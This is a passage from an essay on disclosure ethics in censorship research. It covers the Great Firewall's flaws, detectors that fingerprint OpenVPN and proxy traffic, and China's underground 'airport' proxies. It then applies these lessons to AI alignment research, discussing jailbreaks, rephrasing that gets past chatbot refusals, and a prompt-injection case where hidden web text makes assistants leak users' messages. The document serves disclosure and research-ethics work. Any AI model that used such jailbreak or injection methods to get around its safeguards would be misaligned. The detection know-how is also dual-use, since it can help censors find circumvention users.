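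Researchers also have to guess partly at what a repair will do, because the censor chooses it. They may ask for the filter's removal and get a change that makes it work better. The change of March 13 might be an example. The overload tests had also sent their packets into China from abroad. If the filter now discards incoming QUIC packets without decrypting them, the change that protected users from foreign attackers may also have made the filter harder to overload. Zohaib and colleagues don't report repeating the overload test after that date. Researchers may need to decide separately what to tell the censor about two flaws in the same device, but one repair can affect both.

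Even a repair that blocks no additional sites makes the filter safer to operate and so removes a reason to get rid of it, but this is a weak reason to withhold a report. Fan and colleagues came close to this objection when they wrote that the only correct fix for Wallbleed was to remove the devices. Withholding a report would leave users in danger in the hope that the danger eventually embarrasses the government. There is little to support that hope, since China didn't remove its equipment after the 2010 leak or after Wallbleed. Researchers can make the same argument without leaving users exposed for longer by asking for removal in the report, as Zohaib's team did.

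### When a proper repair would weaken censorship

Some flaws are easy to report but hard to get fixed. Many web filters answer a forbidden request with a page saying that the site is blocked. An attacker can forge a request so that it appears to come from a victim's address, and the filter then sends the much larger page to the victim. With enough requests, the victim's connection fills up. Attackers normally can't do this over web connections because the two machines have to complete a handshake first. But many filters see only one direction of the traffic, so they don't require a complete handshake.

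Bock and colleagues tested the whole IPv4 internet for equipment that attackers could use to flood victims with traffic. China's Great Firewall returned only about 1.5 times as much data as it received, while Saudi Arabia's filters returned about 20 times as much. Some equipment elsewhere kept sending for days after a single request. The victims could be anywhere, including in countries with no censorship. The researchers did not measure how large an attack could become, because that would have meant flooding real networks.

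In September 2020 the researchers sent advance copies of their paper to national emergency response teams, firewall manufacturers and companies that protect websites against floods of traffic. The Record's *Firewalls and middleboxes can be weaponized for gigantic DDoS attacks* (2021) lists 11 countries whose teams they contacted, including China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The researchers published the paper in August 2021 and also released scripts that let network operators test their own equipment.

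The researchers didn't expect governments to fix the problem completely, since that would cost money and could make the filters less effective. Reporting to the censors therefore carried little risk of helping them, but it couldn't be the main defense. Companies that protect victims from such attacks mattered more because they could prepare without waiting for any government. In 2022 one of these companies, Akamai, confirmed real attacks that used the technique. The attackers may have learned it from the paper, but the defenders had more than a year's warning.

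The forged-address attack on QUIC has a similar problem. The filter could check that a connection is real by waiting for the server's reply before blocking. But replies often travel by another route, so the filter would miss some of them and let forbidden connections through. An attacker could also forge the reply. A censor that wants to keep blocking has little reason to make this change, so stopping forged packets at their source is the more realistic protection.

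### When the flaw hurts users and a repair would help the censor

Neither team had to decide the hardest case, in which a flaw endangers users and fixing it would also improve censorship. Suppose a packet crashes a filter for an hour. While the filter is down, banned sites open normally, and a circumvention tool with 500,000 users depends on this. But the crash also sends fragments of other people's traffic to whoever sent the packet.

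The researchers should first look for a way to protect people without the censor's help. If the fragments matter only because some websites still send passwords unencrypted, those websites can encrypt them. If the attack needs forged addresses, network operators can filter them. Either step might reduce the danger enough to leave the tool working.

If nothing like that is possible, they have to compare the two harms, mainly by whether people can recover from them. Someone who loses access may get it back through another tool within days or weeks, but someone whose messages the police have read can't undo that. This favors reporting a leak that can identify people, even if doing so makes circumvention somewhat harder. The case for reporting is weaker if the leaked data is nearly useless to an attacker, or if the tool is the only one still working during a crackdown.

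The decision also depends on how likely it is that someone else knows about the flaw. With Wallbleed, the 2010 script was a public clue, and a second team used it to find the same flaw. When such a clue exists, or there are signs that someone is already using the flaw, each extra month of silence protects users less.

Researchers could reasonably warn the tool's developers privately first, give them a few weeks to move their users to something else, and then report the leak to the censor. People remain exposed during those weeks, so the researchers should set the reporting date in advance and move it up if they see an attack. They should also stop collecting fragments once they have enough to prove the leak. They can ask the censor to remove the filter without suggesting a repair, as in the QUIC report. Leaving out the repair will slow a competent engineer only a little, since a description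 clear enough to act on usually shows how to fix the flaw.

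## Choosing what detail, code and data to release, and under whose name

Leaving a detail out of a paper protects users only if censors can't easily work it out themselves. For most weaknesses in circumvention tools, researchers can wait for a fix before publishing the details. But some weaknesses come from the basic way that proxies and VPNs work, and developers can't remove them in a few months. A paper about such a weakness contains a method for recognizing circumvention traffic that censors may be able to use for years.

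In *How to Do Effective and Impactful Tor Research*, the Tor Project concedes that one team may not be able to develop a complete defense against a new attack. It also warns that researchers can too easily stop after finding the attack, because a top conference may accept a paper on the attack alone.

### Recognizing OpenVPN

OpenVPN is the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services. To find out whether a censor could recognize it, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, played the censor inside Merit, an American internet provider that serves about a million people. Merit gave them a copy of the traffic passing through one of its routers, so their software couldn't interrupt anyone's connection. The detector worked in two stages, much like the GFW's active probing:

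1. A filter examined the first 100 packets of each connection for either of two patterns. Every OpenVPN packet carries a label for its message type, and only a few labels appear while a connection is starting. OpenVPN also sends many short acknowledgments of equal size at the start and almost none later.
2. A second machine probed the suspected server and its neighbors. One probe was a complete opening message, and another was the same message without its last byte. Like the proxies that Frolov and colleagues tested, an OpenVPN server closes the first connection at once but waits for the missing byte on the second.

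Many VPN companies sell "obfuscated" versions for people who need to hide that they are using a VPN. A common method scrambles the packets with a fixed key, but it always turns the same label into the same scrambled value, so a filter only has to count how many different values appear. The detector recognized 1,718 of the 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN connections the researchers made and 34 of 41 obfuscated configurations.

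Over about a week, the detector also flagged 3,638 of the 10 million other connections that were long enough to test. The researchers found supporting evidence for 3,245 of these. Most came from what seemed to be a single smart locker at a university, which contacted its manufacturer every four minutes. If the remaining 393 were all mistakes, the false-positive rate (the share of ordinary connections wrongly flagged) was 0.0039%.

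The paper includes the filter's rules, the contents of the probes, and each company's name and detection rate. A shorter version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, *OpenVPN Is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, reprints one of the algorithms. The researchers withheld the server addresses they had found, because some were not public, and referred requests for data to Merit. When they wrote the paper, they were still informing the companies whose disguised servers they had identified.

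The researchers' best reason for publishing was that VPN companies were making false promises. One advertised that even a customer's internet provider couldn't tell they were using a VPN, and someone in a country that bans VPNs might rely on that. Private reports to the companies would not have warned their customers, and the companies had a commercial reason to stay quiet. The need to warn customers justifies publishing the detection rates, but customers didn't need the exact contents of the probes.

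The companies could at least make detection harder. In 34 of the 41 obfuscated configurations, the disguised server shared a group of eight addresses with an ordinary OpenVPN server, so moving the disguised servers away from the ordinary ones would have helped. Adding random padding to the packets would have hidden the acknowledgments. But OpenVPN's core developers had already declined to build a disguise into the protocol because they didn't want a cat-and-mouse game with censors, so each company had to fix its own service.

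### Handshakes inside encrypted connections

The next study found that many different proxy tools share a pattern, a TLS handshake inside the proxy's own encrypted connection. TLS is the protocol that encrypted websites use. In its opening handshake, the browser sends a short greeting, the server replies with a longer message that usually contains its certificate, and the two agree on keys. When someone visits such a site through an encrypted proxy, the proxy's encryption hides the contents of this handshake but not the size, order and timing of the packets. A direct connection to a website rarely contains a second handshake, so a censor that sees one can suspect a proxy without knowing which tool it is.

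In *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (2024), Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues looked for the hidden handshake in the first 25 data packets of each connection. They sorted packets by four sizes and two directions, which gives eight kinds of packet and 512 possible sequences of three. One test compared how often the 100 most informative sequences occurred with their frequency in real handshakes and in other traffic. A second test grouped packets sent in the same direction without a long pause into bursts and measured how far these were from the bursts of an average handshake, allowing more difference where real handshakes vary more. The detector flagged a connection only if it passed both tests.

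The researchers ran the detector at Merit for 30 days from March 16, 2023. It recognized 85% of their Shadowsocks connections and more than 70% for each of three other widely used protocols. It wrongly flagged at most 0.0544% of ordinary TLS connections. It recognized only 44% of connections using obfs4, which hides packet sizes better, and its error rate on traffic of unknown type rose to 0.61%.

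These detection rates would probably be lower for everyday browsing. The test browser used only TLS 1.2, an older version whose longer handshake is easier to recognize. When the researchers let the browser choose the version, only 38% of connections used TLS 1.2. Still, the censor needs to recognize only one connection to find a proxy's address.

Multiplexing, which combines several streams of data in one connection, helped most and cut the detection rate for Shadowsocks to 19%. Of the eight programs the researchers examined, three had it off by default and two lacked it. But multiplexing works only when several streams are active at once. Padding can't make packets smaller, and multiplexing can add exchanges between the two sides but not remove them. A fuller defense would send traffic on a schedule unrelated to the user's activity, with dummy packets during quiet periods. Xue and colleagues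 left open what that schedule should look like and how much it would slow users down.

The researchers were telling the developers about the weakness while writing. They argued for publication because people in the field already suspected that the GFW was using handshakes this way, and millions of people relied on the affected tools. They also cautioned against calling any of the tools "broken".

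Waiting for a complete fix could have delayed the handshake study indefinitely. Xue, Stanley and colleagues later described another pattern that comes from how proxies work in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*. The user's network connection ends at the proxy, but the web session continues to the website, so the delays at the two levels don't match. A short, fixed delay before publication would have been more useful, because some developers could have switched on multiplexing without writing new code.

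### Why small error rates matter

Nearly all connections are ordinary, so even a small false-positive rate can produce many wrong blocks. At a rate of 0.1%, a million ordinary connections lead to 1,000 wrong blocks. If the same traffic also contains 1,000 proxy connections and the detector catches 750 of them, the censor blocks 1,750 connections, more than half of them by mistake.

| False-positive rate | Wrong blocks per million ordinary connections | Share of all blocks that are wrong, if the censor also blocks 750 proxy connections |
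|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.0544% (nested handshakes) | 544 | 42% |
| 0.0039% (OpenVPN) | 39 | 5% |

The result depends heavily on the number of proxy connections, which is invented. If proxy connections were a tenth as common, 88% of the blocks based on nested handshakes would be wrong. Xue and colleagues expected that at a national firewall their detector would flag more ordinary connections than proxy ones.

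A censor that blocks whole servers rather than single connections can make more use of a weak detector, but its mistakes do more harm. If each connection to a multiplexed Shadowsocks server has a 19% chance of detection, the censor has about an 88% chance of finding the server within ten connections. But at the 0.0544% false-alarm rate, an ordinary server that receives 1,000 connections would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm. Both figures assume that connections are independent. In the Merit test, the false alarms involved about 7,100 servers, and streaming and gaming services were among the most common. A careful censor would exempt known services, wait for repeated detections or confirm each detection with a probe.

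Error rates are therefore among the numbers a filtering engineer would find most useful in such a paper. But researchers can hardly leave them out, because developers and reviewers need them to judge whether the attack is realistic.

### What withholding the code achieved

In the leaked MESA files, one reader's notes assessing the handshake paper mention an error rate of 0.6%. The passage that Lantern quotes attributes this figure to the paper. A chart in the paper shades the area below 0.6% because Wu and colleagues had estimated that error rate for the GFW's rules against fully encrypted traffic. So an outside estimate of what the GFW tolerates passed through two papers to a laboratory that works on the GFW.

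The first drawback the reader listed was the lack of source code. That is some evidence that withholding code makes a paper less convenient for the censor's suppliers, but it probably doesn't delay them for long. The paper describes both tests in pseudocode and gives the size groups and most of the settings. The researchers trained their detector without proxy samples, using only ordinary web traffic, which a national censor has plenty of.

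Without the code, developers also can't easily check whether a new padding scheme would defeat the detector. Researchers could share the code privately with developers they trust. That would leave out many anonymous developers, but they could still build a rough version from the paper, as the censor could.

### Studying "airports" without publishing a target list

Operators of airports, the underground proxy subscriptions popular in China, can go to prison, which is a more serious danger than blocking. Most airports' entry servers are inside the country. Habib and colleagues found 3,431 airport sales websites through Telegram advertisements and a scan of domain names. They bought subscriptions from 35 airports and tested their speed from three Chinese cities. The median download speed was about 132 megabits per second, twice that of a direct connection to the same foreign test server.

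They also tested 368 sensitive websites through 15 airports, and 13 of the airports blocked at least one site. Twelve airports blocked sites related to Falun Gong, and nine blocked news sites. These results were useful for customers, who might otherwise assume that getting past the GFW gives them access to the whole internet.

The researchers decided to publish because airports, which sell access to circumvention proxies, were already public knowledge. Operators posted instructional videos on YouTube, the software for the sales sites was on GitHub, and the police had been shutting airports down for years. The researchers also thought academics could help make a widely used service safer. They couldn't warn the operators privately first, because the operators are anonymous and have no established way to receive reports.

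They did not name the airports they tested, and they withheld the list of sales sites and the fingerprints their scanner used to recognize such sites. They did name seven Telegram channels that advertise airports, after considering that a published list could help the authorities find the channels. Each channel had more than 5,000 members, and anyone could find it by searching Telegram for the Chinese word for "airport".

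Withholding the fingerprints probably protects operators less than withholding the list. The paper names the two software packages behind 95% of the sites and gives an example file location that reveals one of them. Both packages are open source, so a competent investigator could work out the other fingerprints. The list would have saved the police the search and given every local police office names to choose from. It would have gone out of date quickly, since only 15 of the 35 airports were still working in late August 2025, but the surviving sites would have stayed exposed.

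### Withholding and the need for replication

Conferences increasingly expect researchers to release their materials. Since 2025, USENIX Security, which published both of Xue's studies, has expected authors to share code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold.

Full release is easiest when researchers study the censor's equipment from their own machines. Zohaib and colleagues published the code and data behind every figure in their QUIC paper. They also gave the conference's reviewers access to two prepared servers, one in Guangzhou and one in Oregon. In the simplest test, which took a reviewer about five minutes, the reviewer sent a request naming google.com from Guangzhou and checked whether the packets that followed reached Oregon. None of the four experiments for reviewers repeated the attacks that overload the filter or cut off other people's machines. For those attacks,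 the instructions only cover reproducing the published results from recorded data.

Replication protects users as well as science, as later checks of *The Parrot is Dead* showed. If a paper exaggerates an attack and nobody can check its claims, developers may abandon a design that works or spend months on an unnecessary defense.

The Merit studies are hard to check because they used real customers' traffic, which the researchers can't share. A second team would have to repeat the work at another provider, which it could do only if the papers described the method in detail. Protecting the customers' data therefore gave the researchers a reason to publish more about the detector.

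The airport researchers offered reviewers cleaned-up analysis code and combined results "to the extent legally and ethically possible". The package left out the list of sites and the code that found them, so reviewers couldn't use it to confirm the count of 3,431 sites. The exact count has limited importance because one operator can run several sites, and people in the field estimate that there are several hundred operators. For a more important claim, a conference could let one or two trusted reviewers inspect the sensitive material without receiving a copy.

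Withheld data can still leak. The Tor Research Safety Board, a group that advises researchers who study Tor, warns that merely holding a sensitive dataset can put users at risk. In its guidelines, the board asks researchers to collect only data that would be safe to make public. The airport study couldn't have met that standard, since anyone who searches for airports ends up with a list of them. Researchers in that position can set a date for deleting the list, but nobody will be able to recheck it afterward. The Wallbleed team accepted the same limitation when it deleted its data.

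### Pseudonyms and anonymous groups

Researchers also have to consider their own safety, especially if they have family in China or want to travel there. Alipay, the payment service that many airports use, ties each purchase to a person's identity. Habib and colleagues therefore bought their subscriptions with the credentials of someone who was neither a citizen nor a resident of China. They ran their tests of banned sites from machines registered to a non-Chinese researcher who knew the risk.

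Some researchers leave their real names off their papers, as Alice, Bob and colleagues did in their Shadowsocks study. Others publish through GFW Report, a group that studies the Great Firewall and includes anonymous members. The QUIC paper and the airport study each have coauthors at American universities and a lead author whose only listed affiliation is GFW Report.

Anonymity makes it harder to judge researchers' motives and to hold them responsible. If a study harms someone, the victim doesn't know whom to complain to, and no university can investigate. Anonymous authors also give up most of the career benefits of publishing, which may discourage people who know the most about the GFW from writing about it.

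Anonymous researchers can solve part of the problem by working with named coauthors. For example, Stanford's ethics board approved the airport survey, and the consent form told participants whom to contact. But the named coauthors are responsible for work they may not have seen a colleague do, so they need to be able to check it themselves.

A group that keeps the same name for years can earn trust without revealing its members. The airport researchers expected people in China to distrust a survey about circumvention from a team they didn't know, so they asked a trusted organization in the field to post it. About 41% of the valid responses came through links first posted on X, where GFW Report's account shared the invitation. Engineers who work on the GFW publish research under their real names, so a real name doesn't prove good intentions.

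### Who can stop a study or a paper

University ethics boards had little influence over the two detection studies. Both times the board decided the work was "not regulated", even though it involved customers' live traffic. In any case, these boards exist to protect the people in an experiment, and a censor would use the method on people who never took part.

Merit had more power, because the researchers couldn't run the tests without it. It supervised both projects, kept the logs on its own servers and reviewed the source code of the OpenVPN detector before installing it. A provider can refuse access or insist on safeguards, but it has less reason to worry about users in other countries.

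Conference committees can reject a paper, ask for changes or, as SIGCOMM did with *Encore*, publish it with their objections printed above it. USENIX Security now requires authors to discuss ethics in their submissions. But authors write the ethics section themselves, and they can post a rejected paper online or submit it elsewhere. Both of Xue's papers say that reporting to developers was still under way, but give no dates. A committee could easily require the date each developer received a report, and could delay publication if any report was too recent.

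The Tor Research Safety Board tries to reach researchers before they start. It asks them to submit a written plan that covers four points:

- what they hope to learn and why it is useful;
- what they will do and what data they will collect;
- what attacks or risks the work might create or assist;
- why the benefits outweigh the risks that remain.

The board suggests ways to make the plan safer and encourages researchers to publish the assessment with their paper. Its first listed case, from 2016, was about whether people could reach Tor Browser's default bridges, the subject that Fifield and Tsai studied. In another case, an undergraduate team wanted to study communities on the "dark web", and Syverson (2016) sent the students a single reply based on reviews by three board members. The Tor Project has also used the process for its own work. In April 2019 one of its developers drafted a submission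 about data the project planned to collect, some of it to identify bots.

The board can't approve or forbid anything, and it says it can't stop people who don't care about safety. Researchers who run relays still have some reason to follow its advice, because the volunteers who maintain Tor's list of relays remove ones that look suspicious. Researchers who don't tell anyone about their relays may lose them in the middle of an experiment, but the volunteers will probably leave the relays alone if they know about the study and understand its benefits.

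The board has no influence over someone who has already developed an attack in a laboratory and wants to publish it. Its guidelines are mostly about collecting data safely and offer little help in deciding how much of an attack to publish. The review isn't anonymous, so researchers who are hiding their names from the Chinese police would first have to trust the board with those names.

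## Which of these practices suit alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims and follow the rules their developers intend. Companies use this research to train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The same training can make a chatbot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that alignment researchers unintentionally give censors better tools as they make such safeguards more reliable. They write that China's internet regulator reportedly has developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing a chatbot's answers, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that it must refuse. About half of the prompts it must refuse concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to consider who else could use their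 work, but not to stop it, because it also prevents serious harm.

Censorship researchers have faced a similar problem for longer, so some of their practices may help alignment researchers. AI researchers who write about publication usually compare their field with software security, so the parallels with censorship research below are mostly inferences.

### Danger to people and help to an adversary

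Research can endanger people while it is running, as Encore did, or help a censor after publication, as a paper on a weakness in Snowflake can. AI research carries both kinds of risk, and researchers seem to take more care over the first. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own. Of these papers, 91% described measures to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment, such as isolating it from other systems. 57% acknowledged that other people could misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete step against this. These figures come from security research and may not hold for alignment research.

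Alignment experiments seldom put other people at risk, because researchers can question a chatbot from their own accounts. Studies of political censorship are an exception if they rely on volunteers in the censored country, since the company that runs the chatbot can log who asked what. Researchers can avoid this risk by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

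This resembles testing the GFW from abroad and can miss censorship in a similar way, because a company can add filters to its own service that the downloaded copy lacks. Ball and Hackemann report that Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese chatbot, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

### What the adversary gains

Before publishing, censorship researchers ask what a censor would learn that it doesn't already know. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose a similar test for AI in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asking whether attackers would get the knowledge without the paper and whether they could apply it. A paper most helps attackers who can use a method but couldn't have invented it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could say that. Researchers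 should instead ask what they would want the whole field to do.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the same idea in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) that unlock help with cyberattacks. The first score measures how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If that score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating and the scoring stops.

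Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The other scores cover how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how easily people can turn it into a working attack, and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for ease of finding, while a public one gets the full score, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity on this scale.

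Alignment researchers could apply a similar test for censorship by asking what a paper adds to the methods that censored developers already have. Chinese companies filter training data by keyword, train models to refuse listed prompts and apparently screen finished answers, so another paper on teaching a model to refuse would add little.

A paper on making refusals harder to get around would probably help censors more. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found that rephrasing got answers to 74.5% of the English requests that Chinese-developed models had at first refused. Claude and Google's Gemini resisted rephrasing much better, so developers can evidently prevent much of this. But such a paper would also help keep weapon instructions away from criminals, since general training methods usually serve both purposes.

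Governments with weaker AI industries may gain more than China from published methods. Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention in AI models, or attempts to build politically aligned ones, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. Some of these governments may be able to apply a method that they could not have invented, just as a small censor can learn more than China from a paper on the Great Firewall.

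### Telling those who can fix the flaw

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that coordinated disclosure would work as well for AI as it does for software. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user, but many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and a patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would do more to help misuse than prevent it.

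In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) are more optimistic about jailbreaks. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and they want the AI industry to adopt the software industry's disclosure rules. They report that Google thinks such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Even if Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right, they don't refute the earlier argument, because a jailbreak is a flaw in a company's product and that argument was mainly about using AI against people.

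Private reporting of product flaws may work better for AI than for circumvention tools. When a company fixes a chatbot on its own servers, all users get the fix at once, whereas everyone who runs a private Shadowsocks server has to install an update. Open-weight models are harder to fix because the developer can't update copies people have already downloaded.

Few researchers seem to follow the practice. In nine of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, the researchers deliberately got around a model's safeguards, and none of the nine mentions telling the company.

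### Keeping back the most usable parts

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, but held back the larger versions because people could use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published it to show that a malicious group could easily have done the same.

Withholding can still work against some people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that published code matters most to people with limited skills, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model matters most to those who can't afford to train one. By that reasoning, withholding code would hardly slow a large Chinese AI company, even though a reader at MESA listed missing code as a drawback of a paper on detecting proxies. Withholding code might slow a government with few AI engineers more.

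The data may be the part of research on political refusals that a censor could use most easily. Liu and colleagues wrote requests that differed in how much they would help people organize, and had models sort them on that basis. A large labeled collection of this kind would be close to what a developer needs to train a model to refuse. Researchers could publish the results with a few examples and give the full collection only to people who want to check the work.

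Researchers who build attacking agents seldom withhold much. Happe and Cito found that 39% of the papers came with public code and another 11% included the prompts. Only 7% said the researchers had withheld the code or limited access for security reasons. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks researchers to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Such safeguards do little to restrict the use of an alignment method, because anyone who reads a description of the method can use it.

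### Writing the reasoning into the paper

Many papers on censorship explain why the researchers thought publication would do more good than harm. AI conferences ask for something similar but make it easy to avoid. ICML, a leading conference, requires an impact statement, but its 2026 guidelines let researchers use a standard sentence if their paper's likely consequences are the familiar ones for machine learning. Ball and Hackemann think this discourages researchers from reflecting on the risks.

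A conference checklist can also fail to cover alignment methods. One common question is whether researchers have safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) answered that this didn't apply, because it released code but no new data or models. That is a fair answer, since the question doesn't cover what somebody else could do with the method.

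Security conferences are stricter. Happe and Cito list six that reserve the right to reject papers over ethics. One of them, USENIX Security, expects researchers to describe their precautions or list the risks that remain. AI conferences could ask the same about censorship. Researchers with a method for strengthening refusals would then have to say what it adds to the methods censors already have, and what they withheld. They shouldn't have to test the method on political questions first, because a good result would save censors some of the work.

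### Outside review before release

NeurIPS (2026) recruits ethics reviewers for submissions that raise concerns. Researchers can respond to these reviews, and those whose papers are accepted may choose to publish the reviews. The team gets outside advice, but only after the experiments are over. Because publishing the reviews is optional, later committees and researchers have no complete public record to learn from. Narayanan and Zevenbergen saw a similar weakness in how network conferences handled ethics.

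A company can review work earlier, but it may do so for its own benefit. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals before publication. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The aim was to keep a competitive edge, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Reviewers with that aim might hold back a harmless discovery and approve a method that helps censors.

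More secrecy would also make alignment research harder to check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety claims need unusually strong evidence because even a rare failure could be catastrophic. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the result. The sample was small, and only one person coded the papers.

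Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for handling dangerous information, so that researchers can be open without publishing everything. A group like the Tor Research Safety Board could run such a procedure before experiments begin, while researchers can still change what they build and collect.

### A flaw that endangers a chatbot's users

Suppose hidden text on a web page can make AI assistants from three companies send their users' private messages to a stranger. The researcher who discovers this can ask, as the teams that found flaws in the GFW did, whether the flaw hurts users and whether fixing it would improve censorship. This flaw hurts users and fixing it would not help a censor, so the researcher should tell the companies.

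Some companies accept reports of this kind. Google had a program that covered attacks through prompts but excluded jailbreaks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has opened a safety program for problems such as malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

A researcher with a jailbreak that makes a model give weapon instructions has fewer choices. The table shows the routes that Barton-Cooper and Gleave described in August 2026 and the reward that OpenAI (2026) announced in July.

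| Company and type of jailbreak | Route | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | Open program for one model, Claude Fable 5 | Unpaid; researchers coordinate the date of publication with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Bounty program for accepted applicants | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological weapons | Private program paying up to $50,000 | A nondisclosure agreement covers all findings |
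| Google | Feedback forms inside the product | No way to describe the method, and no guaranteed response |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No guaranteed response |

Barton-Cooper tried the last route in October 2025, sending evidence that a model had given clear steps for making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both worked on finding jailbreaks and could benefit from better programs, but they quote the companies' own contract terms. Those terms could keep a researcher from warning other companies that a jailbreak also works on their models. Anthropic's program covering cyberattacks explicitly allows such warnings.

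In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues drew on that work to build a reporting tool, which they describe in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They also surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports, which would be a serious obstacle for researchers like those at GFW Report.

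FLARE-AI lets the researcher prepare one report for everyone:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the researcher to the authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
2. The researcher fills in six required fields and can add more detail, up to 30 fields in all.
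3. The tool suggests recipients, including the affected companies, and the researcher chooses among them.
4. If the report goes to CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, its experts review the report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is warranted. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes this last step.

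Telling all three companies at once would make it less likely that one company's fix exposes the others, as the obfs4 fix could have exposed Lantern. But when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). For now, the researcher might also have to contact each company separately.

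The researcher's first message to a company should include a publication date, so that the company can't delay publication indefinitely by not replying. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the researcher can warn users that the assistant may leak their messages, but leave out the hidden text that causes the leak.

### A censored chatbot that answers anyway

A researcher might find wordings that make a Chinese chatbot answer political questions it normally refuses. Liu and colleagues measured such refusals by setting the same political requests in China, a foreign country and a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. One model, Kimi, gave detailed help with organizing a lawful petition in a Canadian city, but refused when the city was Chinese and suggested official channels instead.

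Here the two questions lead to the opposite decision. The failure doesn't hurt users, who get the information they asked for, so the researcher has no duty to tell the company. Fixing it would improve censorship, which is a good reason not to report it.

The usual rules for AI flaws could still lead the researcher to report it. Under the NeurIPS code, researchers who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. FLARE-AI defines a flaw as anything that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A forbidden political answer could fit that definition, and the tool would then suggest the developer as a recipient. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a reportable flaw involves value judgments about how AI should behave. The researcher can judge differently and leave the company off the list of recipients.

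A report listing wordings that get past a chatbot's refusals could do more harm than one about a gap in the GFW. Engineers who learn of a gap in a network filter still have to design, test and install a repair. The chatbot's company can add the listed wordings directly to the prompts it trains the model to refuse, then update its own service for everyone at once. If it also releases the new weights, people who run the model abroad may get the stricter version. Only copies already downloaded would be unaffected.

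The company could probably find many of these wordings itself, since rephrasing overcame about three-quarters of the refusals in Liu and colleagues' tests. That limits how much a report would teach the company, but it gives the researcher no reason to do the company's testing. The company may not have looked for these wordings, because a refusal already stops users who don't try a second one.

The researcher can publish how often prompts succeed without publishing their wording. Publishing what the chatbot refuses is safer still. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes tests run between July and September 2025 and based on Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese. Its refusals covered topics including freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Like GFWatch's lists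 of blocked sites, such results mainly inform the public, because the company can easily check what its own model refuses.

The decision is harder if the same wordings also get models to give instructions for weapons, because fixing a flaw that endangers the public could then also strengthen censorship. Such an overlap is quite possible, since Liu and colleagues think that aligned models are vulnerable to rephrasing in general, not just on political topics.

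The researcher could send the company only the dangerous examples and leave out the political ones, but training on the dangerous ones might still make the model stricter about politics. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of spillover from safety training one possible reason Chinese models refuse so broadly. If the instructions would give an attacker real help, the researcher should probably report them anyway, because people who lose a political answer may be able to find it elsewhere, while the victims of an attack can't undo it.

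## Where the comparison with alignment research fails

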